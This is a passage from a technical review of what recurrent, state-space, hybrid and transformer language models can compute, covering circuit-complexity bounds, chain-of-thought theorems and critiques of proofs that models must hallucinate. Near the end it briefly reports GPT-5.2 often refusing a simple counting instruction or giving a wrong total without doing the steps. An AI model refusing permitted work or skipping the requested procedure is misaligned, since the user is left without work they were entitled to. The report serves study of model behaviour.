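Merrill and colleagues (2020) turned this comparison into a hierarchy of recurrent designs. They idealised the gates as fully open or fully closed and asked how many bits the state can carry after n tokens. The number is constant for a GRU and grows with log n for an LSTM. They also asked whether a weighted finite automaton could compute the state. Such an automaton multiplies the numbers on the transitions along each path and adds up the results over all paths. An LSTM can compute states that such an automaton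 cannot, because its gates depend on its own previous state.

### Linear updates and the limits of state-space models

That reaction makes an LSTM slow to train. It has to finish each step before it can start the next, so a text of 100,000 tokens takes 100,000 consecutive steps. Newer designs, including the family called state-space models, use a linear update instead:

hₜ = A(xₜ)hₜ₋₁ + b(xₜ).

The matrix A and the vector b may depend on the current token but not on the state. Two such updates combine into one of the same form, because A₂(A₁h + b₁) + b₂ = (A₂A₁)h + (A₂b₁ + b₂). A computer can therefore combine the updates in pairs, as it can with permutations, and process 100,000 tokens in 17 rounds.

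This convenience can leave a model unable to track state. Merrill and colleagues write the state of a state-space model as a sum in which each b(xⱼ) is multiplied by all the matrices that come after it. Circuits with majority gates can add n numbers in constant depth, so the difficult part is multiplying the matrices.

In S4, an early state-space model, A is the same for every token, so the products are powers of one matrix. In Mamba, a later model, A varies but is diagonal (all entries off the main diagonal are zero), so multiplying the matrices only requires multiplying their corresponding diagonal entries. At log precision, TC0 circuits can compute both kinds of product and the rest of each layer. Because the number of layers is fixed, the whole model is also in TC0. If TC0 and NC1 differ, neither model can solve the S5 problem at every length, even though both have a state. The proof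 assumes that the sum gives the same result as updating the state step by step, but rounding can make the two results differ slightly.

The proof no longer works if A can be any matrix that depends on the token. The layer's state vector can then have one entry for each state of an automaton, with a 1 in the entry for the current state and 0s elsewhere, and A(xₜ) can move the 1 to the entry for the next state. A single layer of this kind can simulate any finite automaton, including the one with 120 states.

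Merrill and colleagues tested these predictions on A5, the 60 permutations of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. Composing A5 permutations is in the same complexity class as composing S5 permutations. For each sequence length, up to roughly 20 permutations, they looked for the smallest number of layers that reached 90% accuracy. An ordinary recurrent network and a version of S4 with token-dependent matrices needed one layer at every length. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences got longer.

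The theorem predicts the result on A5. However, these three models also needed more layers on another set of 60 operations, where the theorem makes no such prediction because their composition is in TC0. The models may be unable to represent a solution with a fixed number of layers, since each may recognise only part of TC0, or such a solution may exist but training does not find it.

### Parity and negative eigenvalues

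Mamba also has trouble with parity, which is much easier than S5. In a diagonal model, each entry of the state follows its own rule, h → ah + b, where a and b depend on the token. Merrill and colleagues write Mamba's multiplier a as an exponential, so it is always positive.

If the input to such a model is a string of only 1s, a and b in the first layer are the same at every step. If a is not negative, a larger h never leads to a smaller result, even after rounding, so h can only move in one direction from step to step. A fixed number format contains finitely many values, so h must eventually stop changing. After that, the second layer gets the same input at every step, and the same argument applies to it. Eventually nothing in the model changes, so it gives the same answer for n ones as for n + 1, and one of those answers is wrong.

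With a negative multiplier, a single entry h is enough to track whether the number of 1s is odd or even. A start marker sets h to 1, each 1 multiplies h by −1, and each 0 leaves h unchanged. For 10110, h takes the values −1, −1, 1, −1, −1, and the final −1 means that the count is odd.

In *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn traced the failure on parity to non-negative multipliers. They also found that state-space models can track hierarchical structure with as little memory as possible, and that these models and transformers cover different parts of TC0. Grazzi and colleagues (2025) extended the parity argument to the eigenvalues of non-diagonal matrices. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector that it keeps on the same line, so an eigenvalue of −1 means the matrix reverses that vector. At fixed precision, a linear recurrent network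 whose matrices have only positive eigenvalues cannot recognise parity.

A diagonal model stays within TC0 even with negative multipliers, because the proof for Mamba covers diagonal matrices with any entries. Diagonal matrices give the same product in any order, but the result of shuffling five objects depends on the order of the moves. DeltaNet, a more recent linear design, uses the matrix I − βkkᵀ, where I leaves a vector unchanged and k is a vector of length 1 that the network computes from the token. This matrix multiplies the part of the state along k by 1 − β and leaves the rest unchanged.

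For two entries and k = (1, −1)/√2, setting β to 1 replaces both entries with their average, so (3, 7) becomes (5, 5) and the original order is lost. Setting β to 2 instead swaps the entries, so (3, 7) becomes (7, 3). The original DeltaNet restricts β to between 0 and 1, and Grazzi and colleagues raised the upper limit to 2. With five entries, a suitable k swaps any two and leaves the other three in place, so the layer can track the shuffled objects one swap at a time.

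In practice β approaches 2 but doesn't reach it, unless rounding makes it exactly 2. At β = 1.98, the difference between the two entries shrinks by 2% with each swap, so about 13% of it remains after 100 swaps.

### The cost of more expressive updates

The 2026 comparison of linear and nonlinear networks by Merrill and colleagues examines how much circuit depth each kind of update requires. DeltaNet can solve some problems in a class called PNC1, which theorists consider slightly larger than NC1. Circuits for PNC1 do arithmetic with numbers and accept if the result is positive. Ordinary logic gates need slightly more than logarithmic depth to simulate these circuits, and Merrill and colleagues estimate the overhead at a factor of about 3 for texts of 64,000 to a million tokens.

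At log precision, nonlinear networks such as LSTMs probably need circuits with depth proportional to the square of log n. For the same range of lengths, log n is 16 to 20 and its square is 256 to 400, so these networks would take 16 to 20 times as many consecutive steps as a circuit of logarithmic depth. These comparisons depend on conjectures that the complexity classes are different.

Experiments gave the same ranking. Only nonlinear networks did well on a graph connectivity task that is among the hardest problems in L. Nonlinear networks and linear networks of DeltaNet's general type learned repeated matrix multiplication, while transformers and Mamba did not.

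### What a fixed-size state cannot hold

The size of a recurrent network's state limits how much it can remember, and a better update rule does not raise that limit. Suppose the state has b bits and the task is to repeat an arbitrary string of b + 1 bits. There are twice as many strings as states, so at least two strings leave the network in the same state. It then produces the same output for both and gets at least one of them wrong. This argument does not rely on any unproven conjecture, and it applies to every recurrent design.

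Jelassi and colleagues (2024) contrast recurrent models, which have this limit, with transformers, which keep a key and a value for every earlier token, so their memory grows with the text. When a transformer copies a text, an attention head can find where the last few copied tokens appear in the original and read the next token from there.

A real model can often process a lot of text before reaching its memory limit. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) calculates the memory of linear attention, a simplified form of attention that keeps running sums, so it does not have to reread earlier tokens. A head of dimension d has a state of d² + d numbers. With d = 128 and 16-bit numbers, that is 264,192 bits. A token chosen at random from a list of 100,000 carries about 16.6 bits, so one head could hold at most about 16,000 of them. A whole model could hold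 more tokens of ordinary text, because it has many heads and because ordinary text is often predictable and so carries fewer bits per token.

The order of the input also affects how much a recurrent model must store. If a question about one item comes after a long list, the model must have stored the whole list, but if the question comes first, it only has to store that item.

### Combining attention and recurrence

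Attention is good at looking things up and a suitable recurrent layer is good at tracking state, so many recent designs use both. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that such a hybrid can solve a problem that neither kind of layer can solve alone.

The problem starts with a list of bits and five variables, each holding a position in the list. A series of swaps then exchanges the variables' values, and the task is to give the bit at the position the first variable holds at the end. For example, if the first variable holds 36, the second holds 23 and the only swap exchanges them, the answer is bit 23. A hybrid can track the swaps with recurrent layers and then look up the bit with attention. It can also look up all five bits first and then swap those. A transformer cannot track arbitrarily many swaps if TC0 and NC1 differ, and a recurrent network cannot store an arbitrarily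 long list.

If the input also contains enough blank padding tokens, which give the model more room to compute, a hybrid can recognise every language in NC1. Padded transformers recognise exactly the languages in TC0. The proof for hybrids uses Barrington's theorem: attention layers rewrite the problem as a sequence of permutations of five objects, and recurrent layers apply them in order. Nobody knows whether hybrids can evaluate Boolean formulas without the padding.

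Merrill and colleagues trained small models on versions of these tasks written as short programs. The recurrent layers were Gated DeltaNet, a variant of DeltaNet that also lets the state fade. For the tasks that involve swaps, the training data also included statements that revealed intermediate values.

| Task | Transformer | Recurrent | Hybrid | Hybrid without negative eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
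| Track five variables | Falls quickly with length | Near-perfect | Near-perfect | 36% at 128 updates |
| Look up a bit in a list | Near-perfect | 83% at 64 bits, 68% at 128 | Perfect | Perfect |
| Track variables, then look up a bit | Falls with length | Falls with length | Essentially perfect | 57% at 128 swaps |

Guessing would score 20% on the first task and 50% on the other two. Without negative eigenvalues, the purely recurrent model scored 22% on the first task at 128 updates.

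Merrill and colleagues attribute the recurrent model's poor recall to its bounded state, as the theory predicts. But the counting argument cannot explain errors on such short lists, because 128 bits fit into eight 16-bit numbers and a network's state is normally much larger than that. The errors more likely come from how these layers store information. A layer writes each value into its matrix under a key and reads it back with a query, and the items interfere with one another once they outnumber the key's dimensions.

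The same team then trained Olmo Hybrid, a model with 7 billion parameters, and compared it with Olmo 3, a transformer of almost the same size. Three of every four layers in the hybrid are recurrent. For a text of 32,000 tokens, each recurrent layer keeps about 1 MiB of state, while a standard attention layer would keep 512 MiB. The hybrid reached the transformer's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with 49% fewer training tokens. On RULER, a test of long-context skills, the hybrid scored 76.9 at 64,000 tokens and the transformer scored 70.9 when both used the same method for extending their context. With a different method, the hybrid scored 85.0.

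In smaller controlled runs with up to a billion parameters, the hybrid also learned more from each token. By extrapolation, a transformer would need 1.3 times as many training tokens as a hybrid to reach the same loss at 1 billion parameters, and 1.9 times as many at 70 billion. The hybrid's projected advantage with equal compute is less certain. At 10²² operations, its projected loss is 0.042 lower, but the 95% interval for the difference includes zero.

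It is harder to say how much of this comes from state tracking. After the main training phase, the hybrid scored 17.1 on code against the transformer's 19.6, although the theorems suggest it should do especially well there. After a further phase on selected data, it was slightly ahead, at 32.9 against 32.1. Merrill and colleagues suggest that a more expressive model can learn more of the many small tasks hidden in text, which would make every token more useful even on unrelated benchmarks. This is plausible, but the benchmark scores do not separate the effect of state tracking from that of other differences between the two kinds of layer. Other large hybrids, including Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5, use Gated DeltaNet layers without negative eigenvalues. Those layers cannot swap two entries of their state, so any gain these models get from recurrence must come from something else.

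## What changes when a model writes intermediate steps

An ordinary transformer can perform more consecutive steps by generating intermediate tokens and reading them again before it answers. Recurrent layers also provide more consecutive steps for longer texts, but they require changing the model's design. Generating intermediate tokens removes many of the limits on a single pass, and how many it removes depends on how many tokens the model may write.

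### How written tokens add consecutive steps

A transformer produces one token in a single pass over the input string. To write intermediate steps, it appends this token to the string, runs the same network on the longer string, and repeats this for a number of rounds set in advance. The model recognises a language if, for every input string, the last token correctly indicates whether that input is in the language.

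Each pass through the model cannot start until the previous one has produced its token. A transformer with 30 layers that writes 1,000 tokens before its answer therefore runs 30 × 1,001 = 30,030 layers in sequence instead of 30. Only the written token carries information from the last layer back to the first. A single token carries little information, but that is enough for many tasks.

To compute parity, a model has to track one bit, which records whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. For 10110, it writes "odd, odd, even, odd, odd". Each word depends only on the previous word and the next bit of the input, however long the string is, and the final word is the answer.

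Shuffling five objects works the same way if the model has one token for each of the 120 possible arrangements. Here it composes the three permutations 42315, 12534 and 42153:

| Step | Permutation from the input | Previous arrangement | Arrangement the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42315 | ABCDE | DBCAE |
| 2 | 12534 | DBCAE | DBAEC |
| 3 | 42153 | DBAEC | ABCDE |

Every object is back in its starting place, so the string belongs to the S5 language. A single table with 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries covers every possible step in a sequence of any length. Without the written arrangements, a fixed number of layers would have to compose the whole sequence.

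### Simulating a Turing machine

In *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019) proved that transformers can simulate any Turing machine if they read their own output. Their network uses the original transformer's two-part design, with one layer to read the input and three to produce the output. To simulate a machine with q states and s symbols, the network uses vectors with 2q + 4s + 11 entries.

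A transformer can't overwrite its earlier output the way a Turing machine overwrites the cells of its tape, so each output records the machine's current state and the symbol under its head. From these, the first output layer looks up the new state, the symbol to write and the direction to move. The second layer combines all the moves so far to find which cell the head has reached. The third finds the last time the head was on that cell and copies the symbol the machine wrote there. For example, if the head starts at cell 0 and moves right, right and left, it is back on cell 1, and the transformer retrieves what the machine wrote there on its earlier visit.

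The proof assumes hard attention, position vectors and exact fractions of any length. Without position vectors, the output depends only on the proportion of each symbol in the string, so the network cannot compute whether the number of a's is odd. With fixed precision, position vectors can take only finitely many values, which amounts to using a larger alphabet, so Pérez and colleagues conclude that their transformers are not Turing-complete at fixed precision.

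Ahvonen and colleagues studied transformers of this design with softmax attention, fixed precision and no position vectors. If such a model never stops writing, its output eventually repeats a cycle of distinct tokens. These models recognise only star-free languages in which the order of the symbols doesn't matter, so rereading their own output adds very little to what they can recognise.

### What a given number of steps allows

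*On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* allows any number of steps and unlimited precision. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) counted the steps and limited precision to a number of bits logarithmic in n + t, where n is the number of input tokens and t the number of generated tokens. They proved that t generated tokens are enough to simulate t steps of a Turing machine. Conversely, a Turing machine can simulate the transformer in roughly (n + t)² steps, because each of the n + t positions attends to at most n + t others.

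A number of steps proportional to log n adds little to what a transformer can compute. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that transformers then stay within the logarithmic-memory class L, and they found no concrete problem on which such a short chain helps. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a tighter bound, placing these transformers in AC0 at constant precision and in TC0 at log precision. There are so few possible chains of this length that a circuit can check them all in parallel and keep the one in which every token is what the network would have written. For example, with a vocabulary of two tokens and ten steps for an input of length 1,024, there are only 1,024 possible chains. A larger vocabulary allows more chains, but their number is still only a power of n.

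With n + 1 steps for an input of n symbols, a transformer can recognise any regular language, meaning any language that a finite automaton can recognise. It writes the automaton's state after each symbol, as in the examples above, and uses the last step to accept or reject the input. Regular languages include the S5 language, which a transformer probably cannot recognise in a single pass.

The hard part of the proof is making the model find the k-th input symbol at step k. Attention can produce positions only as fractions such as 1/k, and fractions from different places in the string have different denominators. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with layer normalisation. They represent k by the vector (k, 1, −k, −1), rescaled to length 1. Dividing all the entries by the same number leaves the rescaled vector unchanged, so the denominators no longer matter. The dot product of two such vectors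 is 1 if they represent the same number and smaller otherwise (0.990 for 3 and 2, for example), so saturated attention selects the exact match.

This construction has to normalise a few chosen entries of a vector, whereas a standard transformer normalises the whole vector at once. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore assume "projected pre-norm", a slight generalisation of the usual design that lets each layer select entries before normalising them. The construction also needs high precision. For positions 1,000 and 1,001, the dot product is only about 5 × 10⁻¹³ below 1, and in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic neighbouring positions become indistinguishable from about position 70 on. Log precision supplies the extra bits. The proof shows that a solution exists under these assumptions, but trained models presumably find positions in some other way.

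Even with a linear number of intermediate steps, transformers cannot recognise every context-free language unless some algorithm can parse all of them in roughly quadratic time, and nobody knows of one.

If the number of steps can grow as any power of n, transformers solve exactly the problems in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. This result also requires projected pre-norm, plus a mask that keeps each position from attending to itself. A quadratic number of steps is enough to decide whether a directed graph has a path between two nodes. For an input of 1,000 tokens, that means a million steps. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that polynomially many passes through a large model are probably impractical.

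They credit Feng and colleagues (2023) with an earlier example of this kind of gain, a modular arithmetic problem that transformers can solve with a chain of thought but probably not without one. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) describes the same work as an argument about dynamic programming, which solves a problem by filling in a table of answers to smaller problems.

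Li and colleagues proved a related result for transformers with constant precision, which is closer to real hardware, although the width of their vectors grows with log n. With T steps, such a transformer can compute anything that a Boolean circuit with T gates can. Each token it writes can record the value of one gate, so later steps only have to read the values they need.

They also trained transformers on four tasks: modular addition, composing permutations, repeated squaring and evaluating circuits. Theorists believe that all but modular addition require consecutive steps. Without a chain of thought, the transformers failed at those three tasks or needed very many layers. With a chain of thought, they succeeded once they had more than a few layers.

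The theorem about circuits permits a different network for each input length. With polynomially many steps, these networks can therefore recognise some languages that no computer program can, as non-uniform circuit families can. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses one network for all lengths, so it also works on longer inputs.

In principle, transformers can keep solving new problems as they are allowed more steps. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proved that transformers allowed n^1.01 steps can solve some problem that they cannot solve in n steps. The same holds for larger step counts.

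The simulations above imply that n⁹ intermediate steps let a model solve problems that it can't solve with n. Otherwise, Turing machines would gain nothing by going from n³ steps to n⁹, which contradicts a theorem that Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965. Le and colleagues show that even n^1.01 steps are better than n. If they weren't, padding the inputs with blank symbols would show that n^1.02 steps are no better than n^1.01, and so on up to n⁹, which contradicts the first result. The proof needs no unproved conjecture, but it doesn't identify a natural problem that requires the extra steps.

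### How many steps a problem needs

Proving that a particular problem cannot be solved with a short chain is harder. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this for parity in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*. They showed that the number of tokens a hard-attention transformer writes to compute parity must grow in proportion to the length of the string.

The proof extends Hahn's method of fixing bits. Suppose a string has 10,000 bits, and we fix 1,000 of them so that every vector in the network depends on only a few of the rest. Making one written token constant may then require fixing another 50 bits, or 5,000 bits for a chain of 100 tokens. The model then writes the same chain and gives the same answer whatever the remaining 4,000 bits are, so it must get the parity of some strings wrong. The chain has to grow in proportion to the string for this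 argument to fail at every length.

Amiri and colleagues prove that, under hard attention, regular languages in AC0 need no chain of intermediate steps, while all other regular languages, including parity, need a chain of at least linear length. Parity's dependence on every bit doesn't fully explain why it needs a chain, even though a hard-attention head reads only one position. Whether all the bits are 1 also depends on every bit, yet a single head can check it.

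Linear bounds also hold for finding the median of a list and for computing the middle digit of the product of two binary numbers. Long multiplication takes about N² steps for N-digit numbers, but a method based on the Fourier transform needs a chain of only about N log N tokens. Deciding whether one node of a directed graph can be reached from another requires a chain that grows at least in proportion to the number of edges times the logarithm of the number of nodes.

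In experiments on parity with strings of up to 500 bits, transformers succeeded when the chain gave the state after every bit, every second bit or every third bit, but failed when it gave the state less often. This agrees with the theorem, which allows the chain to be shorter by a constant factor.

But the bound on parity depends on hard attention. Chiang and Cholak's softmax transformer recognises parity without writing any intermediate steps, although with almost no confidence on long strings. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether more realistic attention permits short chains of steps that a model can learn through training.

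Tomlinson and colleagues use a different abstraction. They cut the string at an arbitrary place and let the later part receive only a few bits summarizing the earlier part and a few tokens that it selects from there, a limit that stays fixed as the string grows. Under this limit, majority and finding two numbers in a list whose sum with the last number is a multiple of m both require a number of written tokens proportional to n. Finding a path in a graph requires a number proportional to the number of edges. Following a chain of k lookups takes about k tokens, however long the list is.

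Parity needs no chain in this model, because one bit can carry the parity of everything before the cut. Majority does need one, although a transformer with saturated attention can compute it in a single pass. The two sets of lower bounds therefore differ on which tasks are hard, and Altabaa and colleagues point out that no theorem connects the model with the cut to actual transformers. I put more weight on a bound that both approaches support, such as the one for paths in a graph.

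Tomlinson and colleagues tested their prediction on GPT-5.2 with up to 101 items per problem. With reasoning turned off, its accuracy fell towards chance as the problems grew. With reasoning on, it was nearly perfect, and the number of reasoning tokens rose roughly in proportion to problem size. On two of the tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 8,000 to 9,000 tokens for lists of 101 items, or 80 to 90 per item. Its accuracy on the majority task still dropped to about 75%.

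The theory predicts linear growth, but any procedure that goes through a list item by item would also produce it. The experiments do suggest that much of the intermediate text is unnecessary. With internal reasoning off, GPT-5.2 was nearly perfect at 101 items on the other two tasks when it wrote a visible chain of 200 words, but 50 or 100 words were too few.

### Blank tokens and extra layers

A model can also write tokens without content, such as a row of dots, which act like blank padding in the input. The dots are known in advance, so the passes can run in parallel and the number of consecutive steps stays fixed. As long as the number of dots grows no faster than a power of n, the transformer stays within TC0 and probably still cannot keep track of five objects as they are shuffled.

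Dots are even less useful with hard attention. Amiri and colleagues proved that the number of dots needed for parity grows faster than any power of n, whereas writing out the states takes only a linear number of tokens. In their experiments, dots helped transformers much less than written states did, even when there were far more dots than input tokens.

Extra layers do add consecutive steps. If the number of layers can grow with log n, a network has enough layers to compose a sequence of permutations by repeatedly combining them in pairs. Amiri and colleagues credit this kind of growth to earlier work by Merrill and Sabharwal and mention it as a possible way around their own bounds.

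Increasing a transformer's layers in proportion to log n, where n is the input length, replaces only part of what a long chain of written steps can do. Such a transformer corresponds to a circuit whose depth grows with log n, and most theorists believe that these circuits cannot solve every problem in P. A trained network has a fixed number of layers, so adding depth for longer inputs requires either a new network or a looped transformer, which runs the same layers repeatedly. Tomlinson and colleagues suggest that looped transformers might scale better than written reasoning.

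### "Turing-complete, therefore able to learn anything"

These theorems establish that for every Turing machine, there is some transformer that simulates it using a chain of thought. Whoever proves this chooses the machine and sets the weights by hand to contain its table of rules, without any training or data. The theorems therefore don't support the conclusion some people draw from them, that a transformer with a chain of thought can learn anything. Pérez and colleagues warn that Turing-completeness does not ensure that a network can learn algorithms in practice, and Merrill and Sabharwal give a similar warning about their own constructions.

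The constructions also assume conditions that real models don't meet. Attention has to pick out exactly the right position, using numbers that need more digits as the computation gets longer. The context has to keep every token written. Each token also has to be correct, whereas real systems often choose the next token at random from the more likely candidates, as Kolaitis and Sengupta note. If each step is right with probability 0.999 and errors are independent, a chain of 1,000 steps has only a 37% chance of containing no errors.

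A model may not use a suitable procedure even when it has one. Tomlinson and colleagues turned off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and told it to count the 1s in a string one at a time. It often refused, or gave a wrong total without going through the string step by step. With internal reasoning on, the same model solved these problems almost perfectly.

Limits on what a transformer can compute also limit what it can learn, because training cannot find weights that don't exist. A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. The limits also apply to solutions that have to work on longer inputs. In their lower bounds, Amiri and colleagues allow a different transformer for every length, as long as the number of layers and heads does not grow. Any single hard-attention transformer that works at all lengths meets this condition, so the bounds apply to it too.

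A positive result would have to show that training on short inputs finds a procedure that also works on long ones. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) is an early study of this question. Even such a proof would not mean that everything is learnable, because a model cannot recover a fact that the text does not determine, however many steps it writes.

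### "The context window is finite, so the model is only a finite automaton"

One objection is that a real model can read only a limited number of tokens at once. With a window of 256,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, there are about 10^1,280,000 possible full windows. If the model always chooses the most likely token, the current window determines the next one. The model is then a finite automaton, so the theorems about Turing machines do not strictly apply to it.

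This is also true of a laptop. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 137 billion bits, so its memory has roughly 10^41,000,000,000 possible states, far more than the language model has. We still call it a general-purpose computer, because a short program can sort any list that fits in its memory, and nobody would describe that program by listing the machine's states. Having a finite number of states therefore doesn't prevent a laptop from carrying out general procedures, and it doesn't show that a language model can't.

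Window size still matters in practice, because the input and the written steps share the window. If each permutation in the input and each arrangement the model writes takes one token, a window of 256,000 tokens has room for about 128,000 shuffles of five objects. A procedure that writes n² tokens for an input of n tokens fills the same window when the input is about 500 tokens long.

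## Proofs that language models must make errors

Several authors have used limits of this kind to argue that language models must give wrong answers, however good their training. They want to explain hallucinations, the fluent but false statements these models sometimes produce. Three well-known arguments concern how many bits an attention layer can pass along, how many operations a model performs, and whether any program can learn every function.

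### Finding a grandparent with one layer

To find Ann's maternal grandfather, we look up her mother and then look up that woman's father. Mathematicians call this function composition, because it applies one function to the result of another. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, argue that transformers are bad at it and that this is one cause of hallucination. In outline, for a prompt that lists the mother and the father of each of n people:

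1. An attention layer with H heads, d numbers per head and p bits per number passes at most H(d+1)p bits from the list of fathers to the position where the answer must appear.
2. To find the grandfather in a single layer, that position needs n log₂ n bits from the list.
3. If n log₂ n is greater than H(d+1)p, a single layer must therefore get some questions wrong.
4. Language models consist of such layers, so they cannot compose functions reliably.

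The proof of the first three steps uses a game with three players. Faye knows everyone's father, Grace knows everyone's mother, and Xavier has to name Ann's maternal grandfather. Faye and Grace can each send Xavier a message, but they cannot talk to each other. Grace tells him that Ann's mother is Beth. Faye doesn't know that Xavier needs Beth's father, so her message has to cover everyone's father.

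With four people, any of whom can be listed as anyone's father, there are 4⁴ = 256 possible lists of fathers, so Faye needs 8 bits to identify hers. If she may send only 7 bits, she has 128 messages for 256 lists, so at least two lists share a message. If those two lists give different fathers for Ann's mother, Xavier cannot know the answer.

The same restriction applies to a single attention layer. Each head returns a sum of weighted values divided by a sum of weights. The list of fathers contributes d numbers to the first sum and one number to the second. With H heads and p bits per number, the answer position therefore receives only H(d+1)p bits from that list.

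GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 heads per layer, each of which returns 128 numbers. At 16 bits per number, H(d+1)p is 96 × 129 × 16 = 198,144 bits. The theorem applies once n log₂ n exceeds this, at about 14,350 people. The prompt would then have to state 28,700 facts, but GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens. A window of 256,000 tokens could hold them if each fact took fewer than nine tokens.

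Peng and colleagues also prove that, averaged over random lists, the layer errs on at least R/(3n log₂ n) of the questions, where R is the number of missing bits. For 20,000 people and a layer of GPT-3's size, this is about 10%. The bound can't be much higher, because in the game Faye could send the fathers of 13,868 people, and Xavier would then be wrong at most 31% of the time.

The argument fails at step 4, because GPT-3 has 96 layers and a second layer is enough to remove the obstacle. In the first layer, the position with Ann's name retrieves her mother's name, "Beth". In the second, it retrieves the name of Beth's father. In the game, the second layer amounts to a second round, in which Xavier can ask Faye about Beth. Ordinary text may require another layer or two to collect the words of each fact in one place, but the layers don't need to grow with each additional person. Peng and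 colleagues acknowledge that their result does not hold for multiple layers, although they suspect that a similar weakness remains.

The proof also depends less on composition than the theorem's title suggests. Peng and colleagues note that, by the same reasoning, a single layer cannot answer "where was Einstein born?" from a list of birthplaces if it must produce the answer at the last token. That token does not contain Einstein's name, so the layer cannot yet search for it. This does not show that transformers with more layers cannot look up a birthplace in their prompt.

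### More layers and written steps

Chen and colleagues prove that a text-generating transformer with L layers of limited width cannot follow a chain of L table lookups. Each lookup after the first needs both the previous result and an extra number, and all the extra numbers appear in the last token of the prompt. Earlier positions cannot read that token, so they cannot combine the tables in advance. A transformer without this restriction needs only a number of layers proportional to log L.

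The proof extends the game to one player per table. In each round, players later in the prompt can question earlier ones, but the earlier players retain nothing from the questions. After each round, Chen and colleagues keep a large set of possible tables that have all produced the same messages so far. After L rounds, the last player has received the same messages for two tables that require different answers.

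The theorem applies only to enormous prompts, because it requires H × d × p to be at most n raised to the power 2⁻⁴ᴸ, where n is now the length of the prompt. For two layers of GPT-3's size, n must be at least 196,608²⁵⁶, or about 10¹³⁵⁵ tokens. For 96 layers, n must have about 2 × 10¹¹⁶ digits. No observed failure of a language model can therefore be an instance of this theorem.

Writing out the intermediate parent makes the problem easier still. If the model first writes "Ann's mother is Beth", it then only has to look up Beth's father. Chen and colleagues show that even a small one-layer transformer can follow a chain of L lookups if it writes out L such steps. Peng and colleagues prove that, for long chains, a one-layer model needs a number of written steps at least proportional to √(n/(Hdp)). But the chain in their proof is about that long, so the result means roughly that the model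 has to write one step per lookup, as a person working through a family tree would.

Peng and colleagues make a separate argument about models with many layers. A program can compute a fixed number of layers with working memory proportional to log N, where N is the length of the prompt, if it recomputes earlier vectors as needed instead of storing them. Many complexity theorists believe that programs with so little memory could solve more problems if they were also allowed to guess. If they are right, no transformer can decide in a single pass, for prompts of every length, whether a chain of permitted steps leads from a given start to a given goal. Under a related conjecture, a transformer also cannot evaluate an arbitrary circuit described in the prompt.

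They use this to explain why language models do badly at multiplying long numbers, which they describe as evaluating a circuit. This explanation doesn't work, because multiplication uses a fixed circuit for each length, while the hard problem is to evaluate any circuit that the prompt might describe. Multiplication is in TC0, so these conjectures do not rule out a transformer that can do it.

### How Quanta presented the results

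In January 2025, Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* described these theorems alongside experiments by Nouha Dziri of the Allen Institute for AI and her colleagues. In early 2023, GPT-4 multiplied pairs of three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and pairs of four-digit numbers 4% of the time. It always solved logic puzzles about two houses with two attributes each, but never solved the classic version with five houses and five attributes. After the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on 1.8 million multiplications, it did very well on problems similar to its training data, but scored only 2% on less similar ones that multiplied a four-digit number by a three-digit number.

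According to the article, modern models have scores of layers, and the practical implications of the one-layer theorem were unclear. It quotes Peng as saying that larger models can solve much harder problems but will fail on even harder ones. Haotian Ye, who had worked on the theory of chain of thought, warns in the article that a proof of what models could do with written steps does not imply that real models will do it.

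Quanta Magazine goes further than the evidence when it concludes that some compositional problems will always be beyond transformer-based language models, and that chain of thought only makes their pattern matching more sophisticated. The first claim is true for a fixed model that answers in a single pass, if prompts may be arbitrarily long. But the theorems can't explain the failures in Dziri's experiments, because problems with seven or eight digits are far too short. No theorem supports the second claim, because none of the proofs defines pattern matching or distinguishes it from other computation.

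One experiment in the article suggests a different cause, the way the input presents numbers. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained transformers to add numbers of up to 20 digits. Giving the model extra information about each digit's position raised its accuracy on 100-digit numbers from about 3% to 98%, without a new architecture.

The article adds that state-space models have similar limitations. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) proves one such limit, on function composition, using the same kind of communication problem, but that proof also covers only one layer.

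### Tasks that need more operations

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, make an argument from running time:

1. A model that reads N tokens, each represented by d numbers, performs about N²d operations, whatever the tokens ask for.
2. Some tasks need more operations than that.
3. Nothing can complete a task in fewer operations than the task needs.
4. So the model must fail at these tasks. Agents built on such models must fail too, and they cannot check one another's answers.

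Premise 3 is true by definition, but premise 1 confuses the computation needed for one token with the computation needed for a whole answer. Sikka and Sikka measured Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and found that every prompt of 17 tokens took exactly 109,243,372,873 operations. This supports their claim that the content of the prompt makes no difference, but not the formula, since N²d would be below 3 million even with 10,000 numbers per token. Most of the operations come from the model's roughly 3 billion weights, each of which requires about two operations per token, so their number grows in proportion to N. The formula describes attention, which accounts for most of the operations only in much longer texts.

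More importantly, one such run produces a single token, and each further token requires more operations. At the measured rate of about 6.4 billion operations per token, writing 1,000 tokens takes another 6.4 trillion, or 59 times as many as reading the prompt. The length of the prompt therefore does not limit the total. *The ceiling problem*, an opinion column in the Financial Express, repeats the mistake when it describes the limit as a finite amount of computation for each response. Each response is finite, but its length, and therefore the computation it uses, can vary with the task.

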